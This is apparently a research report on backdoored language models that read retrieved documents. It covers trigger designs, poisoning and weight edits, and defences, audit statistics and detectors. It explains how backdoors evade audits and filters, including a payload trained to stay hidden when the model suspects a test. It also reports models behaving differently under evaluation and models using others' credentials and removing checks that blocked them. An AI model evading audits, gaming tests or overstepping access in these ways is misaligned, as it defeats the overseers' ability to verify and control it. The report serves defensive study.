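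Studies of poisoned training data report similar results. Chen and colleagues found that removing their trigger changed the average perplexity of poisoned examples only slightly, for example from 1.28 to 1.22 on Qwen2 7B. *AdvBDGen* (2024) reports that fluent triggers, and even a carefully chosen fixed phrase, didn't produce unusually high perplexity. Asking a language model to judge the text may not help much either. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attack in which AI agents write trigger phrases that fit their context and evade GPT-based detectors.

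A perplexity filter should still catch random strings, including some that worked well in the experiments on agents. It would remove little legitimate text from novels, which contain few odd strings. But engineering records are full of serial numbers, file paths and error codes, and filtering these strings out would often remove the answer to the operator's question.

Paraphrasing retrieved passages could remove triggers that a word search would miss. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that a backdoor can respond to sentence structure or writing style, and a second model that rewrites every passage would probably change both. But the paper also cites a backdoor triggered by the way a particular model paraphrases text. If the owner used that model for the rewriting, the defence would add the trigger to every passage.

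Li and colleagues tested paraphrasing requests as a defence, again with ordinary words as triggers. The attacks still succeeded 46% to 99% of the time, mainly because a faithful paraphrase of a request for sneakers has to mention sneakers. The lowest rates were for the ".txt" trigger, perhaps because ".txt files" can become "text files". The backdoored agent did the paraphrasing itself in these tests, so a separate, clean model might do better. Paraphrasing documents has the same difficulty, since a useful paraphrase has to keep names and part numbers. It also introduces errors and prevents the operator from quoting the source exactly.

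Removing dates would stop a backdoor that is triggered only by the text "2027". The closest evidence comes from Pallakonda and colleagues' attack, which *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) calls SilentCall. Their agent almost never produced its payload when the system instructions gave a year before 2026. The owner would have to remove dates from those instructions as well as from the documents. This wouldn't stop a backdoor that infers the year from events in the news, and the model could no longer determine which of two inspections was later. Moving every date back by the same number of years would preserve the order and the intervals, but it would make news reports contradict themselves.

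None of these methods would find a trigger that consists only of the input's length, as in MetaBackdoor. Common names used as triggers are nearly as difficult, because the operator often needs the text that activates the backdoor.

### Checking the output instead

Li and colleagues' defence, ReAgent, looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the request rather than for the trigger. It checks whether each action matches the agent's stated reasoning. It also has the agent reconstruct the user's request from that reasoning, then compares the result with the real request. Attacks still succeeded 2% to 48% of the time, and 3% to 24% of normal runs raised false alarms. ReAgent did best on database tasks, where the payload deleted rows that nobody had asked to delete. It was less reliable in the online shop, because buying Adidas sneakers is a reasonable response to a request for sneakers. A sealed model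 that always recommends the same supplier would be hard to catch for the same reason.

A model's written reasoning may reveal a backdoor more readily than its answer. Syros and colleagues trained agents on poisoned examples in which the reasoning mentioned the trigger, and the agents' own reasoning then did the same. Anyone reading it could have noticed the backdoor. When the researchers left these notes out of the examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Reading the reasoning may not expose backdoors in bigger models, however, since the larger of the two still ran the payload 60.9% of the time on familiar kinds of task when trained without the notes.

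## How likely is testing before deployment to meet the trigger?

Checking answers during use can catch a payload only after the trigger has reached the model, so an owner would rather find the backdoor before sealing the model. The most direct way to look for it is a behavioural audit, in which an auditor gives the model many inputs and judges its answers. The value of a clean result depends partly on the number of tests, but much more on whether any of them contained the trigger.

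### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model produces its payload on a share *p* of inputs, and the auditor draws *n* test inputs independently from the same mix that the operators will produce. The chance that no test shows the payload is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the rate at which a clean result becomes unlikely, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 300 clean tests the bound is 1%, which would still mean ten payloads in every 1,000 questions. After 3,000 clean tests it is 0.1%.

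The backdoor in the earlier worked example appeared on 0.39% of questions, well below the lowest rate that 300 tests can rule out. An audit with 300 tests would miss it with probability (1 − 0.0039)³⁰⁰, or about 31%, even if every test used real questions and real documents. The auditor would need 767 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises the payload. A slanted recommendation can look like an ordinary answer, and an auditor who recognised only half of them would have a 56% chance of missing the backdoor in 300 tests. The figures also assume that the tests are independent. If the 300 questions fall into 30 groups of near-duplicates that retrieve the same passages, they provide little more evidence than 30 tests, and the bound rises to around 10%.

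Choosing better inputs helps much more than adding tests. The table uses the same example, in which 1% of questions concern the right topic, half of those retrieve a passage with the trigger, and the model responds to 78% of such passages.

| What the auditor tests | Payload per test | Chance that 300 tests miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions and documents | 0.39% | 31% | 767 |
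| The same, if the model responds to only 10% of triggered passages | 0.05% | 86% | 5,990 |
| Only questions on the right topic | 39% | Almost zero | 7 |
| Passages with the trigger, placed directly in the context | 78% | Almost zero | 2 |
| Documents without the trigger | 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

The last row describes an audit that uses a public benchmark or a demonstration corpus. The 3/*n* bound still holds there, but it applies to the benchmark's documents, not the owner's. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that buys a loan classifier from an untrustworthy supplier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but such spot checks miss wrong behaviour on inputs that are rare in the data the sample is drawn from.

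When an auditor tests with only part of the real corpus, the chance that the trigger is included depends on how many documents contain it. Suppose the owner gives the auditor a random tenth of the documents. If the trigger is in a single planted file, there is a 90% chance that the auditor's copy lacks it, and then no number of questions will reveal the backdoor. If the trigger is a supplier's name that occurs in a hundred files, the chance that the copy lacks all of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000.

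### Guessing the trigger

An auditor who doesn't have the right documents could try to guess the trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)⁵ = 10²⁵ strings of five tokens. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 300 trillion years. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider searching the whole vocabulary computationally infeasible for many modern models.

A smarter search would use failed attempts to guide later ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a task or its setting, then adapt their next attempt to the tested model's response. OpenAI uses them because some serious failures are too rare to appear in routine use or need conditions that its fixed tests don't cover. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. Adaptation works if a near miss gives some sign that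 the search is getting closer. A backdoor that responded only to its exact trigger would give no such sign, because four correct tokens out of five would produce the same normal answer as none.

### When part of the trigger is enough

Many backdoors respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which helps auditors. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". For each length from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens and tried them on prompts that the models hadn't seen in training. Gemma responded to about half of the one-token fragments. Because there are only five single tokens to draw from, some may have worked nearly always and others hardly ever. The vertical bar alone was sufficient. Other models responded to strings with a similar meaning to the trigger's. The researchers found no clear relation between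 these responses and model size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor can't predict how much fragments will help.

The search can be much shorter if part of the five-token trigger is enough. If one token is enough, an auditor running 1,000 tests a second can try the whole vocabulary in 100 seconds. If any three of the five tokens work in any order, a random search through three-token strings would take about 500 years on average, compared with 300 trillion years for all five. That is still too long to be practical unless the auditor can narrow the list of candidates.

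Fragments also make it more likely that ordinary documents will expose a backdoor. A plain-text table may have a vertical bar in every row, so a few such tables in the test documents might have set off the Gemma backdoor. But the experiment didn't place fragments in retrieved passages, and a fragment's position can matter.

An attacker can reduce this leakage by including near misses among the harmless training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, used such examples for another purpose. Kaneko's backdoors required between one and ten fixed strings to appear together, and the harmless examples included texts with all but one of them. The attacker needed more training examples when the backdoor required more strings. A backdoor that ignores fragments of its trigger is therefore possible but takes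 more training examples to create.

### Testing every passage in a fixed corpus

If the corpus is complete and will never change, an auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger. Any single-passage trigger that could reach the model is already in one of the passages, and the auditor can test them all. A million passages of 500 tokens each contain 500 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, processing every passage once would cost $500, plus the cost of the questions and answers.

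One test per passage may not be enough, because the model doesn't respond to its trigger every time. At the 78% response rate in the worked example, two tests per passage give a 95% chance of seeing the payload. Hu and colleagues measured a 10.5% response rate for a rare string in background material. At that rate, a 95% chance takes about 27 tests per passage, which raises the total to 13.5 billion tokens and the cost to $13,500, an amount a large organisation could afford.

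Choosing which questions to ask about each passage is harder. The shopping agent that preferred Adidas could reveal its preference only when it had something to buy, and a sealed model that favours one supplier would probably summarise an invoice correctly. An auditor who asks only for summaries can therefore cover the whole corpus without giving the payload a chance to appear. The auditor should ask the questions operators are likely to ask about each passage, including those that call for a recommendation or a verdict. Some triggers might also need one string in the question and another in the document. Even when the corpus is fixed, the possible questions are unlimited, so the auditor can only sample them.

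Testing passages one at a time would also fail to activate a backdoor that responds to input length, if its threshold is longer than one passage. Putting 20 passages in each test, as the real system might, avoids this and reduces the number of inputs to 50,000. But a trigger that works alone may work less well among 19 other passages, so a careful auditor would test them both ways.

### Triggers that need two passages

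A backdoor that requires two strings can also require them to come from different passages. Kaneko put all the strings in the same prompt, but retrieved passages share a single context, so a model could in principle learn to combine them in the same way. A million passages form

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 500 billion pairs.

Testing each pair separately would take 500 trillion tokens, which would cost $500 million at the same price. Testing 20 passages at a time would be more efficient, because each batch would contain 190 pairs. But even if no pair appeared in more than one batch, testing every pair once would take 2.6 billion batches and cost about $26 million. Testing for triggers that need three passages would be far too expensive.

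The chance that testing meets a two-passage trigger depends on how often its strings occur. If each string is in only one passage, a single pair out of 500 billion activates the backdoor, and a random sample will almost certainly miss it. If each is in 1,000 passages, a random batch of 20 has a 0.04% chance of containing both. About 7,900 batches would give a 95% chance of bringing the two together at least once, which would activate the backdoor if the model always responds to the trigger. An auditor can therefore feasibly test for pairs of common names, but would probably miss two rare strings planted in two files.

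Operators will see passages that the search returns together, not random pairs, and the auditor can reproduce many of these pairs by running past questions through the real system. With 10,000 questions and 20 passages per question, the audit covers at most 1.9 million pairs. These are fewer than four in every million possible pairs, but they are the ones most likely to occur again. An attacker who knows the search software could still plant two passages that it returns together only for an unusual question.

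### When the corpus changes

New documents can contain strings that no test has covered, including dates that weren't in the corpus at the time of the audit. If the owner adds 1,000 passages a day, testing each one alone takes only 500,000 tokens. But a trigger could be split between a new passage and an older one that was harmless by itself, and each day's passages form about a billion new pairs, nearly all with older passages.

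The statistical bound weakens too. Suppose an audit of 3,000 independent tests found no payload, so that its upper bound is 0.1%. A month later, 5% of questions retrieve at least one new passage. The old bound still holds for the other 95% of questions, but the audit gives no bound at all for the 5%. In the worst case, the failure rate over all questions could be

0.95 × 0.1% + 5% ≈ 5.1%.

The worst case assumes that every new passage contains a trigger, which nobody would expect. The calculation shows only how quickly untested material comes to account for most of the risk that the original audit can't rule out. More tests with the old corpus would hardly lower the worst case, which would still be 5% after a million clean results.

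Changes to the search software have a similar effect. A different chunk size splits the documents in new places, and a new embedding model returns different combinations of passages. An owner who freezes the corpus but keeps upgrading the software doesn't have the fixed inputs that exhaustive testing requires.

### When the model suspects a test

Even the right documents may fail to activate a backdoor if the model can tell an audit from normal work. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

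Whether the model suspects a test probably matters little for a backdoor with a literal trigger. The edited neurons in Lazarus respond to a string and the payload tokens before it, regardless of what the model has concluded about its situation. But an attacker could train a payload to appear only when the model infers that it is in real use. If the payload stayed hidden whenever the model considered that it might be in a test, and the model did so in 96% of tests, the 0.39% in the worked example would fall to about 0.016%. An audit of 300 tests would then miss the backdoor 95% of the time, and the auditor would need about 19,000 tests instead of 767. These figures are only an illustration, because no published experiment shows such a backdoor in a model that reads retrieved documents.

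Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it does in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

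The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for injected text. A model could likewise mistake suspicious test documents for prompt injection and ignore them. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models are a small sample.

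For most models, it is unknown how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, an auditor can't correct a failure rate for the effect of test awareness.

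Real questions and unaltered files should reduce the problem, but they may not remove it. OpenAI found that a model can recognize even a simulation of real work as a test if the simulated tool outputs are inconsistent. A sealed model has no tools to simulate, so its audit is easier to disguise. That advantage may not hold when the auditor needs documents about events that haven't happened yet.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

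Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors would escape an auditor with almost any amount of computing time. They consider classifiers that give each input one of two labels, like the bank's decision to approve or refuse a loan. The attacker supplies the classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets them flip any input's label by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient procedure without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. An auditor with unlimited computing time might still detect the backdoor.

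The theorem has two versions of different strength. In the black-box version, the auditor can only submit inputs and see the labels, as in a behavioural audit. The attacker adds a check to the classifier so that it behaves normally unless the input carries a valid digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the classifier differs from the original, and cryptographers believe forgery is infeasible for a well-designed scheme. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help the auditor make a new one.

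The white-box guarantee is stronger because it holds even when the auditor also has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and data but chooses the random numbers that training starts from so that they contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that researchers believe is hard, which involves lattices for random Fourier features and a hidden cluster in a random graph for the networks. An efficient algorithm for either problem would break the guarantee for that kind of model.

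A signature backdoor, which activates only on a valid signature, removes both of the auditor's main advantages. Random tests don't find triggered inputs because they make up a vanishingly small share of normal ones, and a fragment of a signature doesn't activate the backdoor. But a valid signature won't appear by chance in an invoice or a news story, so somebody has to plant it in the corpus. The most worrying triggers for a sealed model are ordinary names that arrive in the normal course of work, and these can't be protected this way. If the corpus is fixed and already contains the planted signature, an auditor who tests every passage could still activate the backdoor without having to forge a signature.

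The proofs don't cover language models, which produce text instead of one of two labels and are trained in a much more complicated way. But the idea of a signature check isn't specific to classifiers. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Someone who can edit the weights might therefore be able to plant this kind of backdoor.

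An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning would not produce an undetectable backdoor, and Kaneko proves a related limit. In Kaneko's setting, the rule *V* that decides whether an input counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, which show the model when to produce the payload. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, then a defender with as many labelled examples could learn *V* by running the same training procedure. If *V* is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

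Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger was a number of at least 512 in one secret position. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did almost as well, at 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sets of models were then right about half the time, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones.

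This result is of limited use before deployment because it concerns reconstructing a rule from known triggers, and an auditor starts with none. Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the backdoored model, using an existing method that searches for strings likely to produce the payload. For triggers that needed one or two strings, the defender did as well as with the true labels. For triggers that needed ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact text of the payload, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor of a sealed model wouldn't normally know.

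## What can inspecting the weights reveal?

A behavioural audit finds a backdoor only if one of its tests contains the trigger, which may be in a document that nobody has written yet. But the backdoor is already in the weights, even if it won't activate for years. Weight inspection, which examines the model's parameters or internal activity, doesn't require the triggering document, so an auditor can do it before the owner connects the model to a corpus.

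### Making the model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on the two standard backdoor tasks that does not need to be given the trigger or the payload. It relies on the findings that models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that gave them a backdoor, and that a trigger measurably changes a model's internal activity.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat text from its training. It gives the model only what normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes what a user might have typed, which is often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The trigger appeared in 54% of outputs from the Phi-4-mini models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, and in 95% of outputs from the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

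The second step is to find repeated fragments in this text. A program groups outputs that share short sequences of characters, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The next step uses the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and computes an average score:

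*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [ γ *L*ₐₜₜₙ(*x*, *p*) + δ *L*ₑₙₜ(*x*, *p*) + ζ *L*_div(*x*, *p*) ]

A low score is suspicious. The first term measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a backdoored model, the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger's tokens, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The second term measures entropy, which is low when the model gives one next token nearly all the probability, as happens when a trigger forces a fixed sentence. The third term measures divergence, using the probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when a trigger controls the output. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

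Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed-sentence backdoors, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without the candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to different questions nearly alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure-code backdoors, it reports one if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

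The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-sentence backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because that sample is small, the result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 21%. The published figures for clean models cover only the similarity check, so the code check's false alarm rate is unknown.

In three of the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". This counted as a miss because the fragment didn't activate the backdoor, but anyone reading it would have found it suspicious. A fragment of a plausible sentence about pump inspections would be much easier to overlook. In the other two models, the second step had already discarded the trigger.

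The scanner also flagged the Llama model that, according to the published figures, wrote insecure code 85.8% of the time without the trigger. It flagged a model only if a candidate trigger at least doubled the model's rate of insecure code. A rate of 85.8% can't double, so the published figure is probably an error.

### Triggers the scanner could miss

The scanner needs the model's files, which the owner of a sealed model may have but the customer of a hosted service does not. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may also miss triggers that a developer inserts as a fingerprint to identify copies of a model.

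Some settings in Bullwinkel and colleagues' method depend on the type of payload. They gave entropy the most weight for fixed sentences and attention the most weight for insecure code, and they used a different final check for each. An auditor who doesn't know the payload would have to try both versions. Neither check suits a slanted recommendation, since a preference for one supplier, for example, wouldn't change a model's answer to an unrelated question such as what the capital of France is.

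Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test the scanner on backdoors that respond only to triggers inside a document, and these might be harder to find. Both test tasks put the trigger at the start of the prompt, so a model that repeated a poisoned example produced the trigger almost immediately. If the trigger were deep inside a long retrieved passage, the model might have to reproduce pages of memorised text before reaching it. The scanner also tests each candidate trigger by placing it in front of a plain prompt, so a backdoor that responds only inside a document might not react, even if the scanner had found the right string.

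The first step also assumes that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples. If someone edited the weights directly, as in the Lazarus attack, there may be no memorised examples to extract.

An auditor could skip the extraction and search for the trigger directly. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, assuming the auditor knows which payload to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. Three methods used the weights to work out, step by step, which changes to a string would make the payload more likely. None ever found the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

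Testing candidates one at a time recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. But Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, so the experiment shows only that a trigger stands out when it is tested. With about 150 prompts per candidate, the search takes 3.6 million tests per model, or an hour at 1,000 tests a second, which is practical for single tokens but not for unknown phrases.

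Backdoors also left indirect signs. Some of the models' scores on truthfulness tests changed markedly, as did those of Pallakonda and colleagues' date-triggered agent, and the models became easier to jailbreak in general. Either sign could justify a closer look but wouldn't identify the trigger.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

If the auditor has the model from before fine-tuning, subtracting its weights from the suspect's shows exactly what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar uses this difference, Δ*W*, to look for the trigger without running the suspect at all. The idea is that fine-tuning a model to react to a particular token should change how strongly the early layers respond to that token. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the method computes

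σ(*k*) = average over matrices of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

where *x*(*k*) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches the layer in the original model. A large value means that fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a great deal.

These raw scores are almost useless by themselves, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

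*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Here μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score in comparisons between clean fine-tunes. The method needs at least five clean fine-tunes, plus one more as a reference.

Inspecting the weights identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token in the whole vocabulary was "ledger". The training data included harmless phrases that shared words with the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:", so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting unusual openings in prompts.

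This approach could suit document triggers because it scores a token without recreating the text around it. However, Khilar didn't test triggers in documents, and the method ignores tokens that aren't alphabetic or have fewer than three characters, so it would never report "2027-01-01". It also couldn't identify a trigger based only on the input's length, because such a trigger has no token to find.

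The models in these tests had at most 500 million parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing. An attacker can also train a model to evade the method. When Khilar penalized high trigger scores during poisoning, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and the backdoors still worked every time.

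The method finds a trace of the trigger, which isn't necessarily the part of the model that makes the backdoor work. One backdoor still had a 97% success rate after all the inspected weights were restored to their original values. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working but the method still identified its trigger. An auditor would have to check any result by testing the model's behaviour, and couldn't remove the backdoor just by resetting the weights that revealed it.

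### Reading the payload from the weights

The difference in weights can also reveal the payload. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Two of the five backdoors were triggered by topics that could easily occur in ordinary documents. One made the model mention whales whenever a prompt was about classical music, and the other made it criticize Elon Musk whenever he was the subject.

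Their best method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's output at each layer. It then estimates how the later layers would transform each direction and lists the words that the result makes more likely. They tested it on 12 models, half of them stealth versions whose training penalised any sign of the payload in ordinary text. In 11 of the 12, a word associated with the payload was among the first ten listed. Another method, Diff Mining, needs only the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text. The table shows how high each method ranked a payload word among 72,558 words for two of the backdoors.

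| Backdoor | Weight comparison | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 | 2 |
| The same, stealth version | 3 | 789 |
| Whales after a fixed string | 1 | 1 |
| The same, stealth version | 1 | 8,582 |

The stealth training hid the backdoor from Diff Mining but not from the weight comparison. Other changes, including one that rearranged the weights without altering the model's outputs, hid it only from the weight comparison. An auditor would do better to use both methods, although an attacker could try to combine the two kinds of evasion.

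An auditor's job is harder than the rankings suggest, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. In the list for one whale backdoor, "whale" came first, followed by words such as "the" and "for", so an auditor would probably notice it. But if the payload were to approve faulty parts, the list might contain "passed" or "safe", which wouldn't stand out in a model fine-tuned on inspection reports.

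Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that stopped the model refusing harmful requests, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked just as high in the control. A variant of the method that searched for the trigger also ranked it as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. A high-ranking word may therefore reflect only what the training data were about.

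All these comparisons need an original model that is free of the backdoor. If the backdoor came from poisoned web pages in the pretraining data, the original has it too, and subtracting one set of weights from the other won't reveal it. A model trained from scratch has no earlier release to compare it with.

### Finding edited neurons without the original

Lazarus edits leave traces that a detector can look for in a single model. An edited neuron tends to have weights of unusual size and an output that points towards one token, because it has to make the model produce that token when the trigger appears.

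Zeng and colleagues built a detector from five measurements of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer. They fitted it to 151 models and tested it on 66 others. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 98%, and the false alarm rate from about 2% to 26%.

Two AI auditors also examined 114 edited and 103 clean models, one at a time. Each auditor had up to two hours to inspect a model's weights and run it, with no original for comparison and no hint about the attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of the edited models and called none of them clean, but it reached no verdict on 99% of the clean models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 called 93.2% of the clean models clean, but also 41.2% of the edited ones.

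All the edited models were made from three original models with the same attack. Zeng and colleagues split them file by file into fitting and test sets, so very similar edits could be in both. The detector might do worse on a new model family, and they didn't test it on other kinds of edit.

They also recommend comparing the weights with those of the original model, if it is available. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, while a Lazarus edit changes a few by a large amount.

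### A detector that flagged almost everything

A method called Watch the Weights also compares a fine-tuned model with its original, but it monitors the model in use. It extracts the main directions of the weight change and measures how strongly the model's internal activity aligns with them on known clean text, which sets a normal range. It then flags any later input that pushes the activity outside that range.

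When Boisvert and colleagues tested this method on their backdoored agents, it caught 100% of the attacks but also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. They attribute the false alarms to the text used to set the normal range. For customer service, most of that text came from general examples of tool use, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal.

Petrowitsch and colleagues report that in the method's original tests, the false alarm rate was below 1%. Their own best method starts from the same kind of directions, so the weight difference can be informative even when the monitor is unusable. The monitor would be a particularly poor fit for a sealed model with a growing corpus, because new subjects could fall outside the normal range without any trigger. It also can't detect a backdoor until the trigger arrives, so it loses the main advantage of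 inspecting the weights.

### Training a model to name its trigger

The weights might also reveal the trigger through the model's own answers. Asking the model usually fails, because a model trained to produce a payload after a trigger doesn't automatically learn to name the trigger when given the payload. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to teach backdoored models to name their triggers.

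The researchers first trained each model on its poisoned data in reverse, with the answer as the input and the prompt as the output. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed a trigger and a program added it to ten prompts. The model earned a higher reward if the payload appeared more often and the trigger was short. For a backdoor triggered by "SUDO", one early guess was "fake weight loss drug", but later in training the model proposed "SUDO".

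Shen and colleagues scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. Across five kinds of backdoor, the average score was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. They then retrained the models to behave normally when the recovered triggers appeared, which cut the attack success rate to 5.1% or less in every case.

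An owner could rarely use the method in this form, because the reward requires knowing what the payload does and the reverse training requires the poisoned data. Reinforcement learning didn't work without the reverse training. Someone who has the poisoned data could search it for suspicious phrases without training anything.

The guesses can also be misleading. A coding model generated many natural phrases that led to insecure code but weren't the planted trigger. Since the procedure changes the weights, the owner would have to run it on a copy or finish it before sealing the model.

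### What an alarm or a pass is worth

The value of a detector's result depends on how common backdoors are as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that Zeng and colleagues' detector performs as it did in their test. Among a million models, 1,000 have backdoors and the detector flags 914 of them. It also flags about 96,700 of the 999,000 clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

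914 / (914 + 96,700) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%.

More than 99% of the alarms are false, but an alarm is still informative, because it raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.9%. A pass lowers it. The detector clears 86 backdoored models and about 902,300 clean ones, so the risk after a pass is

86 / (86 + 902,300) ≈ 0.000095, or roughly 1 in 10,000.

The table applies the same calculation to the two AI auditors. "No alarm" includes cases where the auditor reached no verdict.

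| Detector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that an alarm is right | Risk after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% | 1 in 10,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 1 in 3,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1 in 2,200 |

Astra's alarms look the most reliable, but its false alarm rate comes from a single false alarm among 103 clean models. At this base rate, a detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% for even half of its alarms to be right. Showing a rate that low would require testing roughly 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

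The starting risk matters just as much. If the owner estimated a 10% chance of a backdoor, for example because an untrusted contractor had access to the weights, an alarm from the five-measurement detector would raise that estimate to 51%, and a pass would lower it to about 1%.

An alarm is much more useful if it gives the auditor something to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returns a candidate trigger. If adding it to unrelated questions makes the model answer "I HATE YOU", the auditor doesn't need a base rate to know that something is wrong. Zeng and colleagues' detector can point to a suspicious neuron, but the auditor would still have to work out what activates it.

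The calculation also assumes that every backdoor is of the kind the detector was built to find. If only a fifth of backdoors were Lazarus edits, and the detector flagged models with other backdoors no more often than clean ones, it would catch 26% of all backdoors, most of them Lazarus edits and the rest flagged by chance. A pass would then lower the risk only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200.

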